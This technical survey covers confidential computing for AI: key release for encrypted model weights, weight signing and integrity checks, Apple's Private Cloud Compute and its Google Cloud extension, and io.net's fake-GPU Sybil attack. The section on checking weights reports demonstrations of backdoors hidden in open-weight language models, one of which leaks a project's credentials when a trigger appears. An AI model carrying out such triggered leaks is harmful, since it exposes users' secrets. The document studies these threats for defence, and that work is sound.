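The data encryption key (DEK) is wrapped with a key encryption key (KEK) that stays in the key management service (KMS). When a server starts, the program in its trusted execution environment (TEE) creates a temporary key pair and sends the KMS the wrapped DEK and an attestation document containing the temporary public key. The KMS checks the document, unwraps the DEK and encrypts it to that public key. Encrypting the DEK to a key in the attestation document is the usual defence against relayed evidence.

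NVIDIA's documents leave open what should serve as the key-release authority. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss in more detail where the KMS should be, and each of their options has a drawback.

- The cloud provider's own KMS is the most convenient because it may already support attestation. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account can give themselves permission to decrypt with a simple policy edit. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy.
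- A KMS on the model owner's own machine removes that risk. The owner then has to secure a connection over an outside network and write its own code for checking attestation documents, which is easy to get wrong.
- A KMS inside the TEE keeps the key within the protected boundary for its whole life. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the KMS may have to keep running indefinitely to avoid losing the key.

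A RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defines five security levels for weights. The top two are meant to withstand groups as capable as state-sponsored attackers. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, these two levels effectively require running the key management service (KMS) inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

The program inside the TEE loads and runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require this loader to be generic, so that one version can serve many models and needs few changes. The loader must not contain the model owner's secrets, because anyone can take its image apart. It may use the weights and prompts only as inference requires. Another program on the host starts the TEE and must confirm that the TEE is valid. The KMS must refuse a loader running in debug mode, because someone could observe its operation.

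All parties need access to the loader's source code and assurance that the running program was built from it. If the model owner builds the program, the others can't rule out an added function that copies prompts. The cleanest solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and gets an identical file. NVIDIA's architecture has the model provider build the workload image and reserves this kind of evidence for high-assurance deployments, so by default the bank has to trust the provider more.

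Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer an accelerator with its own isolation, encryption and attestation, and with debugging and performance counters turned off while it works. Ideally the key goes straight to the accelerator, and the host's processor passes along encrypted data that it can't read. Otherwise, as with NVIDIA's current GPUs, the processor decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator, so it needs a TEE too. They also consider attaching an accelerator that lacks these features to a TEE on the processor, but warn that this is not fully secure. They leave the links between accelerators out of scope, although large models depend on them.

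If an operator retires a flawed loader but leaves its hash in the key policy, an attacker can start the old version, receive the key and exploit the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this risk "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" in their paper, and NVIDIA's list of exclusions doesn't include it. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights, which gives an attacker fewer chances to get the key.

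*Confidential Inference Systems* presents a reference design and documents no production deployment by Anthropic or anyone else. It points to a sample project on Amazon's cloud and an exploratory project on the H100. *OpenPcc* (2026) later described an open-source prototype of confidential inference on Intel TDX and the H100, which is evidence that the general approach works on hardware people can buy. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) claims that the industry is already building protection for frontier-scale models on this technology. A named developer's description of a working system would be more persuasive, because the consortium exists to promote confidential computing.

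### Release conditions that travel with the model

Both designs keep the release policy with the key service, so someone who receives the encrypted weights can't tell what conditions the developer set. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest that attaches the conditions to the model. The standard is a developer preview and hasn't reached version 1.0.

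Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the manifest format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the required hardware evidence. Both the model builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, sign it. The broker keeps a record of which manifest it accepts, because an attacker could otherwise write a permissive manifest and sign it with their own keys.

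Requiring two signatures prevents the custodian from quietly changing the published conditions. It protects less against a compromised custodian, who controls the broker and may be able to release the key without checking the manifest.

The broker checks the evidence and delivers the key much as it does in the other two designs. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports OPAQUE's claim that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. That result supports the claim that the package matches its source code, but it is not evidence for the hardware runs.

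The public tests can't confirm the runs on hardware either, because they use synthetic evidence with made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The 91 tests, divided among four levels of the standard (32, 37, 12 and 10), cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, custody while the model runs and the tracking of derived models. Siddique describes the suite as a self-test rather than independent certification.

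He also ran the public example, which makes two requests to a broker. The broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused the request with a changed one, reporting that the measurement wasn't on the accepted list. The example runs in ordinary software, with no TEE or real weights, so it shows only that the decision logic works on those two inputs. A developer who wants to rely on the standard still has to test it on the machines they will use.

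### Withdrawing a key

The manifest lets the builder withdraw access after release. A server's authorisation lasts for a set period, and the protected software has to renew it before it expires. If the software can't, it must stop serving and erase the key.

Suppose the period is 24 hours, a server renews at 11 a.m. on Monday, and the developer withdraws permission at noon. If it follows the rules, the server can keep serving until 11 a.m. on Tuesday, 23 hours after the withdrawal, when its renewal fails and it stops. Being able to withdraw permission is useful when a contract ends or the developer finds a flaw in an approved image.

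Withdrawal depends on the server's software following the rule, which attestation gives the developer grounds to expect. The software also needs a clock that the host can't set back to delay the withdrawal. Siddique warns that changing a status in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. The server must also erase the weights, because they are already decrypted on the GPU and it can use them without the key.

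None of this affects weights that someone has already copied. Decrypting the file requires the key, but the decrypted weights work on any suitable computer without contacting the broker. A thief who took the encrypted file and its key can also decrypt and use the weights without the broker. Encrypting the weights again under a new key protects only the new file, because the old key still opens the old one.

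Shorter renewal periods don't solve the problem, because copying is fast. At 10 gigabits per second, sending out 400 gigabytes of weights takes 320 seconds, so an intruder with an hour between renewals could copy them eleven times. Continuous attestation has the same limit. MITRE and its industry partners have published a draft framework for repeating remote attestation while a workload runs. This could help a broker notice a changed machine sooner and refuse its next renewal, but it couldn't recover anything the machine had already sent out.

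### Checking the weights themselves

The checks so far cover only the machine, so a server could pass all of them and then load an altered model. Common encryption modes detect changes made by someone without the key, but they don't help if the model was altered before the developer encrypted it, or if the model is openly published and anyone can modify and repackage it.

Testing the model's behaviour is a poor way to find such changes. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports two demonstrations. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran in a coding tool and received the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a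 model's parameters. A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could run thousands of prompts without activating it, but either change would alter the file's hash.

Model signing lets users check that a model's files are the ones its publisher signed. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced a common signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing, on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a library that hashes a model's files, whole or in pieces, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone with the files can repeat the hashing and check the signature. A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, since the files may already have contained one when they were signed.

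Hashing a large model's weights is slow. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose moving the hashing from the host's processor to the GPU. They are also concerned that if the processor hashes the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker who can reach the connection or the GPU's memory may alter them after the check (the time-of-check gap).

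A standard hash function works through a file in order, so a GPU with thousands of small processors can't speed up a single hash very much. Spoczynski and Melara use a Merkle tree instead. The GPU divides the weights into chunks and hashes many chunks at once, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

`parent = H(left hash || right hash)`

The root hash changes if any chunk changes. Someone who updates one of 1,024 chunks has to rehash that chunk and recalculate the ten hashes above it, rather than hash the whole model. Developers who fine-tune models frequently would save a good deal of time.

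It is uncertain how much faster a GPU hashes model weights than a CPU does. Spoczynski and Melara say that a CPU needs several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model and a GPU needs seconds. Elsewhere, though, they estimate that a CPU would take 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or roughly 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. They also claim that a GPU would take less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That is plausible only if the weights are already in the GPU's memory, because the fastest connection they consider carries 32 gigabytes per second, or one gigabyte every 31 milliseconds or so.

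The framework's security claims depend partly on hardware that was not yet available. Its developers say it gains hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification only with TDX Connect, Intel's technology for extending a confidential virtual machine's protection to a device. Until then, a remote verifier has no hardware-backed proof that the GPU ran the check.

The paper's sample code also reopens the gap that the method is supposed to close. It reads the model file and sends the contents to the GPU for hashing, then reads the file from disk again to load the model. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads can have the genuine model hashed and the altered one loaded. If the caller supplies no signing keys, the code also marks the file as verified without comparing its hash with anything. People copy sample code, so these faults could end up in real systems even though they aren't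 faults in the method itself.

A safer loader reads the weights once into protected memory, checks them there and uses that same copy. In NVIDIA's architecture, the guest can run this check on the CPU, because the host can't access the guest's memory and the link to the GPU is encrypted. Hashing the weights on the GPU would mainly save time and make it practical to recheck them while the model is running.

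A developer can also combine the two kinds of verification by building its public signing key into the loader and programming the loader to reject unsigned weights. The loader's measurement then covers that rule, so a verifier that recognises the measurement has evidence that the server will load only weights the developer signed. Because the loader contains no hash of a particular model, the same loader can be used for different models. The Weight Custody Manifest has an optional link to OpenSSF Model Signing, which ties the publisher's signature to the weights named in the manifest.

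## How Apple certifies servers before they receive user data

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024, runs tasks for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. When a task is too large for the model on an iPhone or other device, the device sends it to a PCC server, called a node. Before sending the task, the device checks the node's certificate and software. It thus applies the third gate, the release of user data, without help from its owner.

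Owners often don't know when their device sends a request to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in tests on a Mac that proofreading and rewriting ran locally, while summarising a text or an email used PCC. The device chooses between the two in the background and has no setting that keeps every request local.

A node has to decrypt a prompt to run the model on it, so Apple can't protect prompts with end-to-end encryption as it does iMessages. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the design, sets five requirements instead. A node may use a prompt only to answer it and must keep nothing after that. Technical measures must enforce this, so that it doesn't depend on staff following a policy. Apple's administrators must have no way around those measures, even during an outage. An attacker must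 not be able to target a specific user without compromising the system broadly. Outside researchers must be able to check that Apple has kept these promises.

### From the factory to the data centre

Apple builds the original PCC nodes around its own chips. Each node's root of trust is the Secure Enclave, which is also found in iPhones. This separate processor on the chip stores and uses keys without revealing them to the main processor. A node goes through four steps before it handles any prompts.

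1. At the factory, Apple inventories the node's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
2. Apple seals the server and activates a tamper switch, which should reveal whether anyone later opens the case.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams validate it again by comparing data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that derive from a unique secret in the node's Secure Enclave.

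Images can reveal an extra chip on the board, or a swapped part that reports the expected serial number, if someone compares them with the server that arrives. A change to the circuits inside a chip would be much harder to see. The seal and the switch protect the server in transit. If someone replaced the whole server with a look-alike on the way, it would lack the original Secure Enclave's secret.

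Most buyers of AI servers have to check machines that another company designed and that run firmware they can't read. Apple designs the chip, the server and the operating system, so it has far better records to check against. The disadvantage is that nearly all of those records come from Apple.

### The signing ceremony

The accounting firm Ernst & Young has audited the provisioning process. Its June 2026 report includes Apple's description of how it signs the certificates. The signing keys stay offline in hardware security modules, which are devices that sign with a key without releasing it. Members of three Apple teams have to take part in each signing session, so one corrupt employee can't certify a server alone. But all three teams work for Apple, so the rule doesn't protect against a decision by Apple's management.

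One ceremony may cover thousands of nodes, and a program called the ceremony toolkit does most of the work. The participants first confirm that they have an approved version of it. The toolkit then requests each node's runtime measurements and compares them with the approved values in a public log of PCC software. Each node has to pass all five of the toolkit's validation checks before it gets a certificate. Apple states what provisioning as a whole must establish:

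- Apple has maintained an appropriate chain of custody for the hardware throughout its life.
- The node is authentic Apple silicon that nobody has tampered with.
- The node's specification and configuration meet the policies Apple has published for PCC.

These are the goals of the process, not its five checks. Cryptography can largely achieve the second and third goals, but the first depends on records that people keep.

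A fault in the toolkit could cause thousands of bad nodes to be approved in one session. Apple therefore lets staff run one check on one node, and the toolkit can show which records it used so that someone can repeat the check by hand. Another control confirms that the security modules haven't issued any certificates outside a ceremony. The certificate authenticates the node's keys, so an attacker who obtained one for their own key could probably run any software on an ordinary computer and report approved measurements.

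### What the audit left out

Ernst & Young concluded that Apple's controls over provisioning were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. The firm had reached the same conclusion in an earlier report for the year to 31 July 2025, so the two reports cover 21 months without a gap. Both are SOC 3 reports, which give the auditor's conclusion but not the individual tests or their results.

PCC uses Apple's own data centres and colocation facilities, where several companies rent space for their servers. Three colocation operators, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, provide physical security at their sites, and Ernst & Young didn't examine their controls. Apple expects the operators to approve each person's access, review access lists every quarter and revoke access within 24 hours of deactivating a person's record. It also expects cameras at the entrances to server areas, with images kept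 for 90 days. Apple reads the operators' own audit reports once a year.

Auditors often exclude subcontractors in this way, but here the exclusion affects the period after a node receives its certificate. The ceremony shows that the node was sound when Apple provisioned it. If someone opens the node a year later, detection depends on the tamper switch, Apple's continuing checks, and the building's guards and cameras. If Apple discovered the tampering four months after it happened, the camera recordings would normally be gone.

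The audit also excluded Apple's wider cybersecurity programme, the performance and integrity of its AI services, and users' devices. It doesn't cover the servers in Google's data centres that Apple announced in June 2026, because the audit period had already ended and the system description includes only Apple's own chips. The report is intended for Apple, members of its research device programme and its enterprise customers, not for the ordinary iPhone owners whose prompts the process protects.

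### What the phone checks

A request to PCC goes through roughly these steps:

1. The device prepares the prompt, the name of the model and a few settings. It attaches a token showing that it may use the service.
2. It contacts PCC through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the device's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's equipment gets the request without the address.
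3. A load balancer, which spreads work across the fleet, returns a list of nodes that are probably ready.
4. The device checks each node's certificate and confirms that its attested measurements match a release in the public log.
5. It encrypts the request and gives the decryption key only to nodes that passed, by encrypting that key to each node's public key.
6. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

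In RFC 9334's terms, the device is both the verifier and the relying party, so it doesn't have to accept a result from an attestation service, as a cloud customer often does. The relay and the load balancer never have the keys to the prompt, so an intruder in either can't read it. Dittmar and colleagues examined the programs that carry out these steps on macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2 and confirmed that they follow the PCC protocol, including checking the node's attestation.

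Some requests need several nodes. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded the contents of Apple's PCC security guide by mid-August 2026. One entry describes nodes that validate other nodes' attestations for the user's device. The device checks the first node directly and relies on that node's software to check the rest. This is reasonable as long as the first node's measurements match a release that performs the check correctly.

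Apple also tries to limit what can change after the check. The Secure Enclave loads a signed list of permitted programs, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. Before a node handles user data, it enters a mode that allows only processes with an explicit policy. The node has no remote shell, and only predefined logs and metrics can leave it. At every restart, the Secure Enclave chooses a new random key for the data volume, which makes everything previously written there unreadable.

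These measures narrow the time-of-check gap considerably, because an intruder can't install a new program. A bug in a permitted program could still let an intruder in. To make such an attack harder and limit how long it lasts, Apple uses Swift, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, for the parts that control inference, and periodically recycles the memory used to handle requests.

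### Anonymous tokens

Apple has to limit how much each device uses a free and expensive service, but a token that identified the device would also identify the user. It solves this with blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it. In RSA, one widely used signature method, the server has a public key (e, n) and a private key d. The device picks a random number r and uses it to disguise the token m:

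`disguised token = m × r^e mod n`

The server signs this value by raising it to the power d. Since (r^e)^d equals r modulo n, the result is:

`signed result = m^d × r mod n`

The device divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on m. The server received only the disguised value, so when the token is presented later, the server can verify its own signature but can't link the token to the device it came from. A PCC device first gets a long-lived token this way, then exchanges it for batches of single-use tokens.

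Dittmar and colleagues found that the live service handled these tokens less strictly than Apple's documentation describes. Some single-use tokens worked several times. The servers didn't check that a device's two kinds of token belonged together, and they skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code. None of this exposed anybody's prompts, and a request still needed a valid single-use token. These gaps mainly weaken Apple's control over how much people use the service.

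The design of the tokens matters more for privacy, because the two kinds of token contain values that can reveal which requests came from the same device. Only the node that processes a request receives all the parts needed to link it to others. A compromised node could therefore link the requests it processed, even if it couldn't tell whose they were.

### Target diffusion

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might still defeat one node's hardware. It therefore tries to make a single compromised node of little use for spying, an approach it calls target diffusion. Only a few nodes can read each request, and the load balancer that chooses them has no information about who sent it.

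Suppose the fleet has 10,000 nodes, the device encrypts each request for 50 of them, and every node is equally likely to be on the list. Apple's post gives no figures, so these are only an illustration. The share of requests that one compromised node has the key to read is:

`50 / 10,000 = 0.5%`

The node will normally receive far fewer than 0.5% of requests, because only one of the 50 nodes needs to process each request. If the work is evenly spread, it gets 1 request in 10,000, or 0.01%. To read the full 0.5%, the attacker would also have to intercept encrypted requests on their way to other nodes.

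The protection is weaker for one person over a long time. For somebody who sends 200 requests, the chance that the compromised node can read at least one is:

`1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%`

if the attacker intercepts all the traffic, and about 2% if the attacker sees only what the node receives. The attacker can't choose that person in advance, but a prompt may contain a name or an address that identifies its author. More compromised nodes also change the result quickly. With 100 of them, or 1% of the fleet, about 40% of requests would be readable by at least one bad node if the attacker could intercept everything. The hardware checks therefore have to keep the number of compromised nodes very low.

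An attacker who also took over the load balancer could put one compromised node on every list, raising its share from 0.5% to 100%. Apple responds that outsiders can audit the choice of nodes statistically. In a sample of 1,000 lists from the example fleet, an average node would appear five times. A node that appeared 1,000 times would be obvious, but one that appeared ten times would be hard to spot because about 3% of honest nodes would appear at least that often by chance. The audit is even harder in practice because the load balancer favours nodes that are ready for work, so even an honest choice isn't uniform.

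Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security company, points out that this approach also limits the harm from hardware that leaks data. To exploit many such leaks, an attacker must observe the right machine at the right moment, which is difficult without controlling where a victim's request goes.

### What a public log lets researchers check

The transparency log is a public list of the measurements of all PCC software. A device won't send data to a node running software that isn't on the list, so Apple can't use a special build on live requests without leaving a permanent record of it.

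The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't remove or alter one without detection. Such logs usually combine their entries into a Merkle tree, like the one that Spoczynski and Melara use for model weights, and the operator signs the root. A device needs only a few of the tree's hashes to confirm that a release is in the tree with that root. A separate proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. The operator could still show one tree to researchers and another to a chosen victim, so devices and researchers need a way to confirm that they have seen the same root.

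Apple publishes the software as well as its measurements. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, an October 2024 post, describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac download each release and start it in a virtual machine. Researchers can test the software with demonstration models, alter it, observe its behavior and check the transparency log's consistency. Apple has also released the source code of some components, including those that create and check attestations and the one that filters logs leaving a node. It pays up to $1 million for an attack that lets an outsider run code of their choice with full privileges, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

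This is much more than most cloud services offer, and a researcher can test claims that Azure's customers, for example, have to accept on Microsoft's word. But Apple doesn't provide reproducible builds, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the released source matches the program on the nodes. Dittmar and colleagues note that the published programs also lack the labels that make machine code easier to follow. Their experience with the tokens shows that source code alone isn't enough, because the published code contained a check that the live service apparently didn't perform.

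A release can also process prompts before anyone outside Apple has seen it. Apple commits to publishing the software within 90 days of the log entry or when the related device updates come out, whichever is sooner. A harmful release logged on 1 March could therefore run until 30 May before researchers received a copy. The log makes it likely that researchers would eventually find out, which should discourage Apple from trying, but that would be too late to protect the prompts already processed.

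Apple also writes the phone software that performs all these checks, so a software update could weaken them without any change to the nodes. Researchers can examine this software too, as Dittmar and colleagues did, but their findings apply only to the versions they tested.

### Approved software can still keep a copy

A measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does with a prompt. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) reports a small experiment on this problem. Its example is Apple Reference Image, a system Apple announced in September 2026 for proving that a photograph is genuine. The phone uploads the raw image to PCC, where a node has to decrypt it to verify the camera's signature and convert it to an ordinary JPEG.

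Husain and Nguyen wrote two server programs that resize a photograph and return it. One keeps nothing, while the other also calculates a gradient, the adjustments a neural network would make to learn from the image, and saves part of it. Both programs were in the experiment's log of approved releases. When tested with 27 photographs, both passed every check and returned identical files. The client rejected the second program when the researchers removed it from the log, so the checks were working.

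The saved gradient was as good as a copy of the picture. For one neuron in the network's first layer, the gradient of the weights equals the input multiplied by the gradient of the neuron's bias (a number added to its result). Anyone who has both can therefore recover the input by division:

`input image = weight gradient / bias gradient`

Apart from rounding errors, the recovered images matched the 64-by-64-pixel versions the network had received. Each image needed about 48 kilobytes. The extra work added at most 57 milliseconds, and under 7% for all but the smallest files, so users would be unlikely to notice.

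The experiment didn't use Apple's software, and Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple learns from users' photographs. The experiment also leaves out much of what PCC adds to attestation. Apple would have to publish the second program, and researchers paid to look for flaws might find the extra code or the way it sends data out. The saved data would be lost at the next restart unless the program could send it out, and PCC restricts what may leave a node.

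Husain and Nguyen still identify the assumption that is hardest to remove, which is that someone has read and understood the approved software, including the model's weights and any settings that change its behaviour. They recommend that Apple state exactly what may leave a node, give the photograph software no permanent storage or outside connection that it doesn't need, and have independent reviewers verify those restrictions. Such restrictions are easier to check than intentions, because a reviewer doesn't need to understand everything a program computes to confirm that it has no way to send data out.

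### Moving PCC into Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to servers that it does not design or house. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that its newest models, developed with technology from Google's Gemini, need NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks. Apple's own servers continue to run alongside the Google Cloud servers, according to InfoQ (2026).

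| | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Apple silicon with Secure Enclave | Intel processor with TDX |
| Accelerator | Part of the Apple chip | Separate NVIDIA GPU in confidential computing mode |
| Hardware record | Component inventory, images, tamper switch and certificate | Append-only ledger of the hardware in the fleet |
| Building | Apple or a colocation operator | Google |
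| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |

TDX is supposed to keep the host out of a confidential virtual machine, but Apple still counts the firmware and the host's operating system among the components that need to be trusted. Like the software inside the virtual machine, they must be open to public inspection and allow no administrator access. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that the attestation covers both the guest and the host. If a flaw let the host observe a protected virtual machine, an attacker would still have to get hostile software onto a host whose approved programs are public.

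On 11 August 2026, Google Cloud's *Release notes* for confidential virtual machines reported that Google was addressing such a flaw, a vulnerability affecting TDX firmware. The notice is a good reason not to depend on TDX alone, though it isn't evidence of a leak from PCC. Apple also separates functions inside the protected system. A dedicated process reads the incoming network data for each request, and the attested keys are in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

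The ledger is a cryptographically verifiable list of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. An Intel processor's signature doesn't show where the processor is, but if a verifier accepts only machines in the ledger, an attacker can't buy a similar server, extract its keys and pass it off as part of PCC. The ledger is also append-only, so nobody can add a machine for a day and then erase the entry. Its protection depends on how well each machine is inspected before being added. Apple's 2024 post described imaging and tamper switches, but its June post gives no details of such an inspection.

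### Two roots of trust

For any component that an attacker could use to leak user data, Apple requires software attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. One available root is Titan, Google's security chip, which checks a server's early firmware and gives the machine a cryptographic identity. Apple didn't specify in the June post which roots it combines for each component.

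If a component needs valid evidence from both Intel and Titan, an attacker who has forged only Intel's part, as TEE.fail did, still can't pass. If each root had a 2% chance of being broken in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance of both being broken would be 0.04%. The failures probably aren't fully independent, because both chips are in the same server and someone who can work on one undisturbed may be able to work on the other. Google also makes Titan and controls the building, so a pair without Google's chip would give better protection against a Google insider.

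As with CPU and GPU evidence, the verifier has to confirm that both reports describe the same machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking the evidence from a confidential virtual machine to measurements from a TPM, so that a verifier can tell whether both come from the same physical server. The verifier must still trust the cloud provider to issue the TPM's certificates correctly, but does not have to trust it to keep the data confidential.

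Two roots of trust protect against false evidence about software, but not against a flaw in a genuine processor or GPU that exposes the data it is working on. As Husain and Nguyen point out, the Google Cloud version also requires users to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. The extension makes forgery harder but creates more places where a mistake could expose a prompt.

### How much of the extension is in place

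Apple said in June that PCC on Google Cloud would move gradually towards the full set of protections during a summer preview, so users' requests could reach these servers before every protection was active. Google's announcement, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), described the platform as already meeting rigorous security and confidentiality requirements.

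In July, InfoQ still described the service as a preview, with its regions and capacity undisclosed. Apple had promised an updated security guide later in the year. The contents list that ConductAtlas recorded by mid-August includes topics such as image generation and the analysis of home security video, but none named for Google Cloud. None of these accounts shows that the full protections were active by the end of the summer. For now, the ledger and the second root of trust are better treated as commitments than as independently confirmed protections.

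The same list includes an agent that holds conversations over a persistent connection and keeps a limited amount of information between requests. In 2024 Apple promised that a node would keep nothing after returning its answer. An assistant that uses tools may need to keep some information during a conversation, and the guide describes this retention as bounded. But researchers now have to check when a node deletes the information and who can access it until then, which is harder than checking that a node keeps none.

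Apple promised to publish all the programs for the Google Cloud version and to give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode through its bounty programme. Live access would improve on a virtual machine running on a Mac, because researchers could test the actual Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has a similar service. SiliconANGLE's *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data* (2025) reports that Google presented it in November 2025 for AI features on Pixel phones whose models are too large to run on the device. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes servers that use Google's own TPU accelerators inside protected areas named Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. The phone uses attestation and encryption to connect to them. In a technical brief, Google makes the same central promise as Apple, that nobody except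 the user can access the data, not even Google.

Google presents supplying the whole system itself as an advantage, and a single supplier does leave fewer firms to trust and fewer places where different firms' products fail to fit together. But if Google makes the phone software, the accelerators and the root of trust, no other vendor provides evidence that could expose a false report. PCC on Apple's own servers has the same weakness. In the Google Cloud version of PCC, Apple approves the software, while Intel, NVIDIA and Google supply the hardware that attests to it.

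## Accepting machines and endpoints run by strangers

A company that rents out GPUs owned by members of the public has no factory records or custody of them, and it often knows a supplier only by an account name and a payment address. io.net runs such a marketplace, where owners connect their GPUs to a network and customers rent them by the hour. In spring 2024, suppliers also expected a share of the cryptocurrency tokens that io.net was about to launch, which gave them a reason to register GPUs that didn't exist.

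### The false GPUs at io.net

On 28 April 2024 io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, published an account of what he called a Sybil attack, in which a few people pose as many participants. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes him saying that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect some ten days earlier. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports his later, smaller counts. Chainspot reproduces figures from Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive who had publicly questioned io.net's numbers.

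| Count | GPUs | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Fake GPUs trying to connect | About 1.8 million | Shadid |
| Largest published total | 564,306 | Shkreli |
| "Verified" after io.net's first tests | 120,000 | Shadid |
| Real, active and able to join a cluster | About 12,000 | Shadid |
| Counted by hand in io.net's public explorer | 11,107 | Shkreli |
| Offered when Shkreli tried to hire some | 7,648 | Shkreli |

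About 2% of the published total was real and usable, according to Shadid's final figure. The news reports repeat his numbers and include no independent count. But Shkreli's hand count is close to Shadid's final figure, and the two men had no reason to help each other. An io.net executive even hinted that Shkreli was planning a competing product.

The attackers got past the heartbeat check, in which each machine sends a short message at intervals to show that it is still connected. According to CryptoRank's *Io.net CEO details recent Sybil attack and new security measures*, they imitated the signals of genuine GPUs, and the new connections sent valid heartbeats and at first looked normal. A heartbeat shows only that some program is running and can reach the network, so an ordinary laptop can send thousands of them under different names. Protos adds that people were selling virtual GPUs for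 this purpose, and that attackers used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear in the explorer.

io.net already had a better test but used it selectively. Notes in IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, from before the token launch, describe sending heavy jobs to workers that the team suspected of being fake, which then failed to complete them. A faker who avoided suspicion avoided the test.

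The remedy was to test every machine. *Proof of Work*, a page of io.net's documentation, describes an hourly puzzle that can load a device for up to 15 minutes, and a check that the device has as much memory as its owner reported. A supplier can't be hired without passing. Cryptocurrencies use the same kind of puzzle, and *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2026) gives the general form. The verifier sends a random string σ, and the machine has to find a string x for which the hash H(σ || x) starts with t zeros. If these are binary zeros, the machine needs about 2^t attempts on average, and the verifier can check the answer with one hash.

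The number of attempts needed to solve a puzzle depends on luck, so a single puzzle is a poor measure of a GPU's speed. If the time limit were three times the average for the claimed GPU, about 5% of honest GPUs would fail, and a GPU half as fast would pass 78% of the time. Repeating the puzzle every hour helps. io.net's memory check also helps, because two GPUs with similar hashing speeds may have very different amounts of memory.

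io.net doesn't run this puzzle on a machine while a customer is renting it, since it would take up the capacity that the customer is paying for. During a rental it relies on a "proof of time-lock", which is meant to show that the GPU is fully committed to the job. *Business technical*, from io.net's developer documentation, explains the choice. Each layer of a neural network needs the output of the layer before, so checking a result partway through means repeating all the work up to that point. io.net therefore decided to prove that the customer gets the machine's time, and leaves open whether the machine calculates correctly.

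io.net now also requires suppliers to deposit tokens, which it may confiscate, and tests each device again just before each hourly payment. Even so, *Overview* records that io.net stopped paying rewards for AMD Threadripper processors after reports that people were registering false ones. A "verified" GPU may also be unsuitable for cluster work. Nansen, a cryptocurrency research firm, counted 327,000 verified GPUs on the network in March 2025, of which apparently only about 5,350 were ready to join a cluster. That gap isn't evidence of fraud, because a genuine GPU can have too slow a connection for cluster work, but a customer who needs a cluster should ask how many GPUs are ready to join one.

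### Timing a matrix multiplication

Hashing and AI use different circuits in a GPU. A more direct challenge is to set the machine a large matrix multiplication, which is most of what a neural network does, and time the reply. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² results needs n multiplications and about as many additions. For n = 16,384:

`2 × 16,384³ ≈ 8.8 trillion operations`

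For 16-bit matrix arithmetic, NVIDIA's published peak rates are 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 and about 989 trillion for the faster version of the H100. The ideal times are therefore:

`A100: 8.8 / 312 ≈ 28 milliseconds`

`H100: 8.8 / 989 ≈ 9 milliseconds`

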